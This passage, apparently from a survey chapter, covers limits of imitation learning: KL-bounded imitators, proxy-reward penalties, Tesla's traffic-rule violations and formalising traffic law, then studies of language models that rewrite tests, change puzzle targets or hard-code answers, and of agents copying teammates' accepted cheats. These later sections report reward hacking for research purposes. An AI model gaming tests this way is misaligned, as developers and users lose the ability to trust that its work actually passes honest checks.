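Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is to replace the imitator with the one from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, rather than averaging over them. Suppose a chair blocks the robot's path and two hypotheses remain. Under one, the person would go left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1. Under the other, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator goes left with probability 0.2 and right with 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.7, it asks the person what to do.

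If the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A KL limit measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. If the owner would never cross the rug, no policy that meets the limit can cross it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

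The robot's probability of asking a question tends to zero as it learns, because the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum over all time. The number of questions may still grow without limit, since a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition. A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build the imitator. The exact version cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a collection of ordinary networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

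Other work suggests that some reliance on help is unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that would be learnable without the danger, the rate of asking can fall towards zero while the agent comes close to the best achievable safety. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to agents that also pursue reward in settings where some mistakes are permanent. Their agent has to transfer what it learns between similar states. This works for a second chair beside the first but is riskier at the edge of a rug, where positions a few centimetres apart can need opposite answers.

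### Limiting the states a policy reaches

A robot can also diverge from people through many small changes, none of which looks unusual. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that favours saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the original policy in its actions, but over time the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there.

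They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r, above zero, across the situations that the original policy visits. If the new policy visits no others, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Each gain is the improvement over the original policy, in standard deviations of the reward. χ² is the ratio of how often the new policy visits a situation to how often the original did, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus one. Suppose r is 0.9 and the new policy visits only a tenth of the original's situations, each ten times as often. Then χ² is 9, and the proxy has to rise by more than 1.3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement.

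In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could flow freely. A pandemic simulator had a proxy that ignored the political cost of restrictions. The table gives the true reward in these two simulators and the glucose one, where higher is better (traffic and glucose in thousands):

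| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the worst results, but only the penalty on states and actions clearly improved on the original glucose policy. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that take many steps.

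These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, chosen by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that designers normally can't do this because they don't know the true reward. They also found that policies trained by this method still visited situations that the original policy never reached. The penalty relies on a discriminator to tell the two policies' visits apart, and the discriminator had too little training. More training greatly reduced these visits, though they caution that a discriminator may still miss rare events. Their own method trains the policy against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. This gave better worst-case results, but designers still have to choose the correlation, and a low value can make the policy overcautious.

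### The price of staying close

A tight limit prevents good departures from the demonstrations as well as bad ones. The recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge contained neither the extra diamonds nor the reappearing key. A quantilizer based on that one recording could only have replayed it, and a looser limit on distance would not reliably have allowed the diamonds while excluding the key. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar drawback in their proposal, which they expect to allow "decently-superhuman" performance but not the best possible.

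*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) measures this drawback in language models. Training with a KL penalty produced a much better policy than training without one when the learned reward was an ordinary one. With a reward model trained to score unfamiliar answers cautiously, the policy did better without the penalty, which had been excluding good policies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly penalises unusual answers when choosing the best of N, and proves that this helps in a simplified setting.

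Limiting how far a policy can move from its starting point does not guarantee that any loss in true reward will be small. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small example with such a limit. With one flawed reward, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.60. With another, whose error favoured something the starting policy already did, it fell to 0.04.

Demonstrators' own violations are errors of this kind, because the policy can repeat them while staying close to the demonstrations. If people break a rule in one run out of five, as drivers might with a speed limit, a quantilizer with q at 20 per cent may break it every time. A KL penalty is no stricter. If a language model has learned a trick from its example answers and uses it half the time, further training can make it use the trick every time with a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from the original model.

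## Driving: when the demonstrators break the rules

Drivers break some traffic laws so often that a system trained to copy them can learn to break them too, and keeping it close to the demonstrations won't prevent this. Britain's Department for Transport measures car speeds where traffic flows freely. In 2023, close to half of cars exceeded the limit on motorways and 30 mph streets, and about a tenth did on single-carriageway country roads.

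A cloned policy that sampled its speed from human driving data would speed about as often as people do. A policy that always takes the most probable action could break rules less often than people do, or more often. It stops every time at a stop sign if 40 per cent of drivers roll through, but never stops if 60 per cent do.

Crashes, on the other hand, are almost absent from the data. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier compiled to win approval in Europe, includes counts of minor collisions. People driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had 7,828 in 2.8 billion miles on North American local streets, or one in about 359,000 miles. At that rate, 100,000 miles of recordings would contain 0.28 of a collision on average. A policy trained on them would have many examples of speeding but almost none of what happens when a car gets too close to another.

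### Adding the missing crashes

Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, worked on the shortage of crashes first. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. Separate software turned the sensor data into a simplified overhead map of the road, traffic lights and other vehicles, and the network used this map to predict where the car should go next. The researchers found that imitation alone was not enough, even with this much data and the map supplied.

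Bansal and colleagues therefore made synthetic mistakes. A program shifted the car sideways and turned it slightly midway through a recorded stretch of driving, then fitted a smooth path back to the original route. This gave the network examples of recovering from an error, which good drivers rarely provide. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The researchers added losses that penalised the network whenever its predicted position overlapped with another object or with ground outside the road. They switched off the imitation loss on a random share of examples.

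To discourage the copycat shortcut, they also hid the car's past motion in half of the examples. In simulation, the network trained by imitation alone failed to get safely past a parked car, while the version with all the additions usually succeeded.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, replaced the added losses with reinforcement learning. They combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of city driving with a simple reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly, but in the hardest situations the combined method had over 38 per cent fewer failures than imitation alone.

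Both projects made driving safer, but neither penalised speeding or rolling through a stop sign. Collision penalties are easier to combine with imitation, because the recorded drivers were also trying not to crash. A speeding penalty would conflict with the imitation loss in every recording where the driver was speeding. The designers would then have to decide how much human-like driving to give up to follow the law.

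### Scoring planners on the rules

Newer tests score some traffic rules directly. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe one that multiplies several pass-or-fail terms, including whether the car caused a collision, ran a red light or drove against the traffic, so a serious violation can cancel the planner's points for progress and comfort. On the test's hard scenes, a planner with hand-written rules scored 51.3 out of 100 and a learned planner using cameras scored 23.1. Imitation does not explain the whole gap, because the rule-based planner was given the true positions of everything around it.

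The test also cancels a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This makes sense when the driver had to enter the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. But the planner also avoids the penalty when the human drove badly, so what counts as a violation depends partly on how the human drove.

Tesla tested its own software on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025, with trained safety drivers on board. Tesla reports more than 230,000 individual tests and no safety-critical events. Results varied with the rule:

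| Rule or situation | Tests | Failures | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to trams | 1,181 | 0 | 100 |
| School zones | 652 | 3 | 99.5 |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5 |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9 |
| Staying out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9 |

That is one failure for every 14 stop signs and one for every 40 traffic lights. A failure means the safety driver took over to keep the car safe or prevent a violation. The count therefore depends on the driver's judgement. A driver who thought 35 km/h acceptable in a 30 km/h zone might not have intervened.

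These figures could reflect human habits, the difficulty of detecting when each rule applies, or both. People roll through stop signs more readily than they run red lights, but a stop sign is also easier to miss than a traffic light, and bus-lane restrictions often depend on markings and times of day.

### The investigations of Tesla's software

Tesla sells the software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It can do most of the driving, but the person at the wheel must watch the road and remains legally responsible. On 7 October 2025 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document, covers about 2.88 million cars and lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

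Many of the reports concern red lights. In six of the crashes, a car entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Another 22 reports allege that cars entered opposing lanes, crossed double-yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. Eleven more describe cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some reports fall into more than one group.

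By December 2025, NHTSA had 80 complaints and reports, which it described as allegations or possible violations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) added railroad crossings to the inquiry and asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include what the software perceived, whether that perception was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do.

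Tesla needed several extensions. According to Carrier Management (2026), the company asked for the first because it had thousands of records to review by hand. NHTSA then gave it until 13 April to describe its software changes (NHTSA, 2026) and allowed it to deliver the crash-by-crash answers in stages up to 17 April (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). In early September, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reported that the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and that NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

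A separate case concerns Tesla's robotaxis, which use an automated driving system rather than the supervised product. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that they exceed posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA opened the petition, which covers about 1,000 vehicles, on 9 October 2026. Its supporting evidence was three links to videos, and there were no reported crashes. Opening a petition means only that NHTSA will consider whether to investigate. It had not decided as of 13 October, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

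### The Belgian road test

In November 2026 the car website Jalopnik ran a widely shared story about FSD, Woodard's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (2026). It drew on an earlier study, whose findings Fox Business had covered on 23 September in Sinkewicz's *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (2026). Landymore's *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (2026) traces the findings through the cycling magazine Momentum Mag to Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety.

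The Belgian safety group Johanna.be drove about 400 km over three days in July. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that Tesla's FSD exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. Landymore puts the share at 55 per cent of the zones. In 90 per cent of them, the car displayed the wrong limit, often 50 km/h, even though it had recognised the 30 km/h sign moments earlier.

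The group also tested six cycle streets, where Belgian law gives bicycles priority and forbids cars to overtake them. The software did not display the correct speed limit in any of them, and it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, so the driver sometimes had to stop it. The testers found FSD generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists. A three-day test by a campaign group is limited evidence of how often the violations happen, but the group filmed the attempts to overtake.

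### Did imitation cause the violations?

Tesla says that a neural network at the core of FSD learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and that obedience to traffic rules emerges from that learning. It doesn't follow that the network learned any particular violation from human drivers.

Speeding has a simpler explanation, which is that Tesla designed a feature that raises the car's maximum speed when the traffic is faster. Tesla asked European regulators for an exemption so that, in certain cases, FSD could exceed the speed limit it had detected to match the surrounding traffic. Tesla defends the feature as a correction for wrongly detected limits and as a way to avoid driving much more slowly than everyone else.

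To support this, Tesla examined 680 European driving samples in which the feature had raised the maximum speed and the car was exceeding the detected limit. In 98 per cent of them, the car was no faster than the median of the vehicles around it. If the detected limits were right, most of those vehicles were speeding too. The car can therefore copy other drivers' violations on the road without having learned to speed from any recording. But every sample had at least one other vehicle nearby, so the study doesn't cover speeding on an empty street.

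The Belgian results suggest another cause. If the software recognises a sign for 30 and then displays 50, the error arises between reading the sign and settling on the limit. An outdated map might cause this, as might a rule that drops the sign's limit too early. A learned habit of ignoring speed limits would not explain the wrong display, though the software could have both faults.

Designers can also program a violation deliberately. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove a feature that let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. A rolling stop alone therefore doesn't show that a car learned the behaviour from people.

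The cycle-street case is more likely to reflect a gap in the demonstrations. On most roads, overtaking a slow cyclist is normal and legal, so a network trained on few examples of cycle streets would probably do the same there. Tesla also trains on what it calls "golden" data, recorded by trained operators, including nearly two million miles from Europe. This should reduce bad habits in the data. But Belgium is not among the eight countries Tesla lists as having the most mileage, and even perfect driving on other roads doesn't show the network how to drive on a cycle street. A gap is a plausible explanation, but Tesla has not said how many cycle streets its recordings contain.

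The red-light crashes are harder to explain as copied habits, because few people stop at a red light and then drive into crossing traffic. Sina reported that investigators took the full stops as a sign of bad decisions rather than bad vision. NHTSA does not draw that conclusion in its opening document, which includes complaints that the car failed to detect or display the signal correctly. In a separate investigation of poor visibility, NHTSA notes that FSD relies entirely on cameras. A car could also see the lights correctly but respond to the wrong one, such as the signal for the next lane.

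Imitation might still contribute indirectly. American drivers often stop at a red light and then legally turn right, so the recordings contain many examples of cars moving off on red. A network that failed to link this behavior to right turns could also move off on red when going straight. This is only a hypothesis, and nothing in NHTSA's documents supports it over the explanation that the system misread the signal.

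Tesla's crash timelines could help distinguish some of these causes, since they should show whether the software had detected a red light when it planned to go. Engineers could test for imitation directly by removing the recordings in which people break a rule, retraining the network and checking whether it breaks the rule less often.

### Turning traffic law into formulas

Removing those recordings requires a program that can recognise a violation. Researchers often write the rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always" is usually written G, and the rule for a speed limit is

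G(v ≤ v_max),

where v is the car's speed. A stop sign needs a rule about the recent past. One version is that whenever the car crosses the line, there must have been a moment in the previous five seconds when it was within two metres of the line and its speed was at most 0.5 km/h.

In a version called signal temporal logic, a formula gives a score as well as a true-or-false result. The score for the speed limit is the smallest value of v_max − v(t) over the whole drive. A car that reaches 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone scores −14, while one whose top speed is 28 km/h scores +2. The stop-sign rule only has to be met at some moment, so its score is the largest value instead of the smallest. A car that slows only to 3 km/h near the line scores 0.5 − 3, or −2.5. Engineers can use such scores to filter recordings, to penalise violations in training, or to reject a planned path before the car follows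 it.

The engineer chose the 0.5 km/h in the formula. Traffic law requires a stop, but noisy sensors rarely measure exactly zero, so the program needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is too large, the program permits rolling stops.

Other rules leave much more to the engineer. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules into formulas. German law requires a driver, as a rule, to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed v, the follower takes δ seconds to react, and the two cars can brake at rates a and b. The gap then has to be at least

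vδ + v²/(2a) − v²/(2b).

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with equally good brakes, a computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs a gap of 9 metres, and a person who takes one second needs 30. If the car behind can brake at only 6 m/s² and the car in front at 8 m/s², the computer and the person each need another 19 metres. The law gives none of these numbers. An automated car that kept a gap of 9 metres could satisfy the formula and still alarm other drivers. The phrase "as a rule" also allows exceptions that the formula leaves out.

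### When rules conflict

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule at once. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to handle this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule in a rulebook scores a plan by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero meaning no violation. The rulebook also ranks the rules. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less. Some rules may be left unranked relative to each other, and as a result some plans may be too.

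Suppose a delivery van has stopped on a two-way street with a solid line down the middle. The car behind can get past only by crossing the line, which takes six seconds, and another car is approaching. All three plans below avoid a collision if everyone reacts in time:

| Plan | Shortfall in the gap to oncoming traffic (s) | Time over the line (s) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | 3 | 6 | 0 |
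| Wait for a gap, then pass | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 | 0 | 600 |

Leaving room for oncoming traffic should rank first, so the car can't pass immediately. If not crossing the solid line ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits ten minutes for the van, and it would wait all day if the van had broken down. If avoiding delay ranks higher, the car passes when there is a gap, as most drivers would. But it would also cross the line to save a single second, because a strict ranking ignores how badly the car breaks the lower-ranked rule.

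Weighted penalties handle this trade-off better. With one point for each second of delay and 50 for each second over the line, passing in a gap incurs a penalty of 320 points, compared with 600 for waiting, so the car passes. If the van were leaving in a minute, the penalty for waiting would be only 60, and the car would wait. The drawback, as with the cup robot's delivery bonus, is that a large enough delay could also outweigh the penalty for endangering oncoming traffic. A designer could combine the methods by ranking safety strictly first and weighting the rest, or by counting only delays longer than, say, 30 seconds.

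Some traffic laws include exceptions. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code generally forbids crossing a solid white line on the driver's side of the centre, but allows it where necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. A program that flagged every crossing would wrongly flag these legal ones. NHTSA's complaints about double-yellow lines need the same care, since whether a crossing is illegal may depend on the situation.

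Designers still have to write the exception as a formula that defines "clear". An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 80 metres in the six seconds that passing takes. With a two-second safety margin, the road has to be clear for 107 metres. If a bend limits the view to 90 metres, the car may pass without the margin but can never pass with it. Recordings of people passing vans would help designers choose the margin, but they would also include drivers who took risks and didn't crash.

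"Stationary" is just as difficult. A van making a delivery is stationary, and so is the last car in a queue at a red light, but drivers shouldn't cross into the opposite lane to overtake the queue. The program has to work out why the vehicle has stopped and whether it will soon move. In the United States, it must also recognise when a school bus has stopped to let children on or off, because drivers generally may not pass the bus while its red lights are flashing. Claims Journal reports that US regulators are investigating Waymo because its cars failed to slow fully or stop for school buses.

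## Language models: what example answers leave open

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to text. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss for a whole answer is the sum of −ln p over its tokens. People write some of the example answers, but often a stronger model, called the teacher, writes them, and a smaller student model learns to copy it.

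Developers commonly follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts new problems and an automatic check scores the results. The example answers leave as much open as the cup deliveries did. Thousands of correct programs do not show that editing the tests is forbidden, because an honest programmer leaves the tests alone. Unlike the cup robot, a language model also reads instructions, so developers can state a rule in words. The model can therefore also learn different things from the same answer, depending on the prompt that comes before it.

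### A few cheating answers among thousands

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used the Countdown number puzzle to build a task in which cheating is easy to measure. The model might have to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 with basic arithmetic, using each number once. It receives two short program files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with a test that checks the answer. The model has to return both files, so it can fill in the blank honestly, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that everything passes.

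The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. A cheat is an answer with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0. The researchers used the proxy reward and a reward for correct formatting in reinforcement learning, and used the true reward only for measurement.

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally rewrote the test when it couldn't solve a puzzle. They kept every answer that passed, as developers commonly do with machine-written examples, which left 15,599. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2 per cent, were cheats. The filter could not remove them because an answer that rewrites the test always passes.

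The student models almost never cheated right after fine-tuning on these answers, but several began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cheated on 96.3 per cent of puzzles when it always chose the most probable token and on 85 per cent when it sampled. The same model did not learn to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

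The training method helps explain how so few examples can have such a large effect. The model makes eight attempts at each puzzle, and training raises the probability of those that score above the average for the eight. A model that cheats in 1.2 per cent of attempts has about a 9 per cent chance of cheating at least once in eight. If the other seven attempts fail without cheating, training rewards only the cheat. A model that was never shown the trick may not produce any cheats to reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B stopped trying to solve the puzzle above and rewrote the test, although 83 − 10 − 96/6 would have solved it.

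Not every model followed this pattern. Two of the eight, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, so clean examples do not guarantee that a model won't cheat. Even after fine-tuning on the cheats, Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training may explain the differences, but they did not test this.

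They tested whether the smaller models had seen too few cheats by building sets of 2,000 answers in which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats. Models given the two larger shares began cheating sooner. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a cheating rate of about 80 per cent on all three sets. With 5 per cent cheats, Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19 per cent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 per cent. With the larger shares, both ended between 45 and 52 per cent.

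Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of cheats matters, whereas earlier work on data poisoning found that a roughly fixed number was enough regardless of dataset size. Comparing datasets of equal size can't settle this, since doubling the proportion also doubles the number. The two experiments used datasets of different sizes, so comparing them is more informative. Llama-3.2-3B cheated on fewer than 20 per cent of puzzles after training on nearly 190 cheats among 15,599 answers, but on about 80 per cent after training on 100 among 2,000.

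The examples may also teach a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, as its teacher had, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had no teacher, always changed the target. But the models also differ in size, so the teacher may not explain why they cheated differently.

The trained models also cheated on tasks other than the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were cheats rose from 3 per cent before any of this training to 38 per cent after it. On these problems the trained models typically wrote the expected answers directly into the program, so they had learned something more general than how to rewrite one test.

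The most effective remedy was to remove the cheating answers before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B then almost never cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78 per cent of puzzles, more than with any other remedy. Developers need a way to check the true reward to do this, but only once and on a fixed set of answers. A penalty during reinforcement learning for tampering with the files also worked, and it requires only comparing the files before and after. When the prompt strictly banned tampering, the model stopped cheating but also stopped solving puzzles.

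### Honest answers written under the wrong instructions

Removing every cheating answer may not be enough if the honest answers come from a model encouraged to cheat. In 2025 researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, using programming problems whose prompts included several tests, one with a wrong expected result. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case.

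The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding special cases, and it cheated in 28 per cent of its answers. They drew ten answers to each problem, chose honest ones, and threw out any remaining cheats. They also checked answers by hand and removed two or three cheats that an AI judge had missed. This left 146 honest answers.

They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these same answers with two different prompts. When they kept the instruction to pass the tests at any cost, the model cheated less often on new problems of the same kind. But when they deleted the instruction, so that the honest answers followed an ordinary prompt, it cheated significantly more often than before training.

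The model had written out its reasoning before each answer, and training used both the reasoning and the code as examples to imitate. Half of these reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass them, and 20 per cent identified a test as wrong. One trace identified an incorrect expected value and discussed adding a special case, but the model then wrote a correct program.

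Training on such traces could increase cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that a model given an ordinary prompt thinks about passing the tests in 10 per cent of its answers and cheats in half of those, so it cheats in 5 per cent overall. Training on the honest answers might make it think about the tests in 50 per cent of its answers but cheat in only 20 per cent of those. It would then cheat in 10 per cent overall. A model that already thought about the tests nearly every time would cheat less after the same training.

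The results with other OpenAI models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the instruction made GPT-4o cheat more, but it reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training.

Researchers who discussed the results disagreed about how surprising they were. Some said the training had simply rewarded reasoning about cheating, and predicted that most of the effect would disappear if the model trained on the final code alone. The experimenters agreed that this test would be valuable but had not run it. Most of the reasoning traces also looked innocent. In a random sample of ten, the experimenters judged two suspicious and one borderline.

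The other possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that was trained to cheat at computer chess and then produced sequences of numbers, which contained no readable reasoning about cheating. Three students that learned from the numbers cheated in 62.5, 62.5 and 50 per cent of their games, while the control models showed no increase. But these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the text does, and they trained on 100,000 examples instead of 146.

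Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, so the tests on other OpenAI models help separate the two explanations. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it, so a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini, so a hidden signal may have added to it.

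The experimenters also reported that training on honest answers with the instruction deleted caused nearly as much cheating as training only on cheats with the instruction kept. One critic called this comparison misleading, because a model trained on cheats that follow a request to cheat may mainly learn to follow instructions. The experimenters do not think deleted instructions explain why today's leading models cheat, and they found the effect in only one kind of programming task.

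### Reversing the mismatch

Some of the same researchers then reversed the procedure in a method they call *recontextualization*, which does not require correcting the flawed reward. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages some fault, then trains on those answers paired with a prompt that allows or even requests the fault. The model learns from good answers to behave well even when the prompt invites bad behaviour, and training does not teach it to give bad answers when asked for good behaviour.

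In one test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and an AI judge picked the best by a crude measure such as keywords or length. Training on the chosen answers increased specification gaming whenever the researchers used the same prompt for generating answers and for training, even if that prompt discouraged gaming. When the training prompt was more permissive than the generation prompt, gaming fell below its starting level. A general invitation to overfit the measure worked better than a description of the specific trick, so developers may not need to foresee exactly how a model will game the measure.

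The method is less useful when the reward is already good. In another test, the reward depended on a lie detector. When the detector caught 70 per cent of lies, recontextualization led to less deception than ordinary training. When it caught 95 per cent, ordinary training did better, reducing deception from 11.2 to 4.4 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent for recontextualization. The researchers later found that the gain with the weaker detector came largely from a side effect of their training algorithm, since random prompts did about as well. They have since changed the algorithm.

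Training a model on answers that don't match their prompts may also teach it to ignore prompts. In one test, recontextualization reduced flattery without making the model's answers worse, but the model scored about two points lower on a separate test of following precise instructions than it did after ordinary training.

Khalifa and colleagues tried a related method called inoculation prompting on the number puzzles. During training, the prompt told the model that it could rewrite the test. The model did so nearly every time, but it almost never did after the researchers removed the hint. Its ability to solve the puzzles without cheating fell early in training and only partly recovered, so the researchers preferred removing the cheats from the examples.

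### Copying another agent's cheat

A language model can also imitate examples it comes across in use, without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with coding agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong result. The instructions forbade altering the tests or writing special cases for them, and required agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent broke the rule.

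In teams, each agent could view the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. This was a worse version of the mistake that let cheats through the filter in *Countdown-Code*. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

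In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna, agents that cheated (%) | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1, agents that cheated (%) | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra, agents that cheated (%) | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The 44 per cent cheating rate for gpt-5.6-luna with no cheat to copy probably comes from the sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate test, 30 of 68 agents working alone (also 44 per cent) cheated when given that sentence. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

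Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents copied the same code far more often when the record marked it as accepted than when it marked it as rejected or left it unmarked. When the record also showed that auditors had later withdrawn the approval, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. That is still high, and permission cannot explain why agents would copy a cheat that had lost its approval.

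The cheat also shows a method that works, and it may be the only one an agent finds in the record, because every correct program fails the faulty test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Marking bad examples as bad is therefore probably much less reliable here than removing them would be, although Vaid did not test removal.

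Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on the next problem, even when that problem's record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the effect did not last beyond the conversation.

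Cheating could spread between agents without any sign of approval. Vaid linked 256 agents so that each saw the code of six neighbours, with no marks to show whether that code had been accepted or rejected, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held that share at 12 per cent. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

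Warnings worked best before the check had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unmarked cheat, but 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This does not show that Claude models in general resist copying. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed agents ten pieces of code from a teammate trained to cheat. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, then cheated in 85 per cent of its own submissions. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 17 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than 1 per cent.

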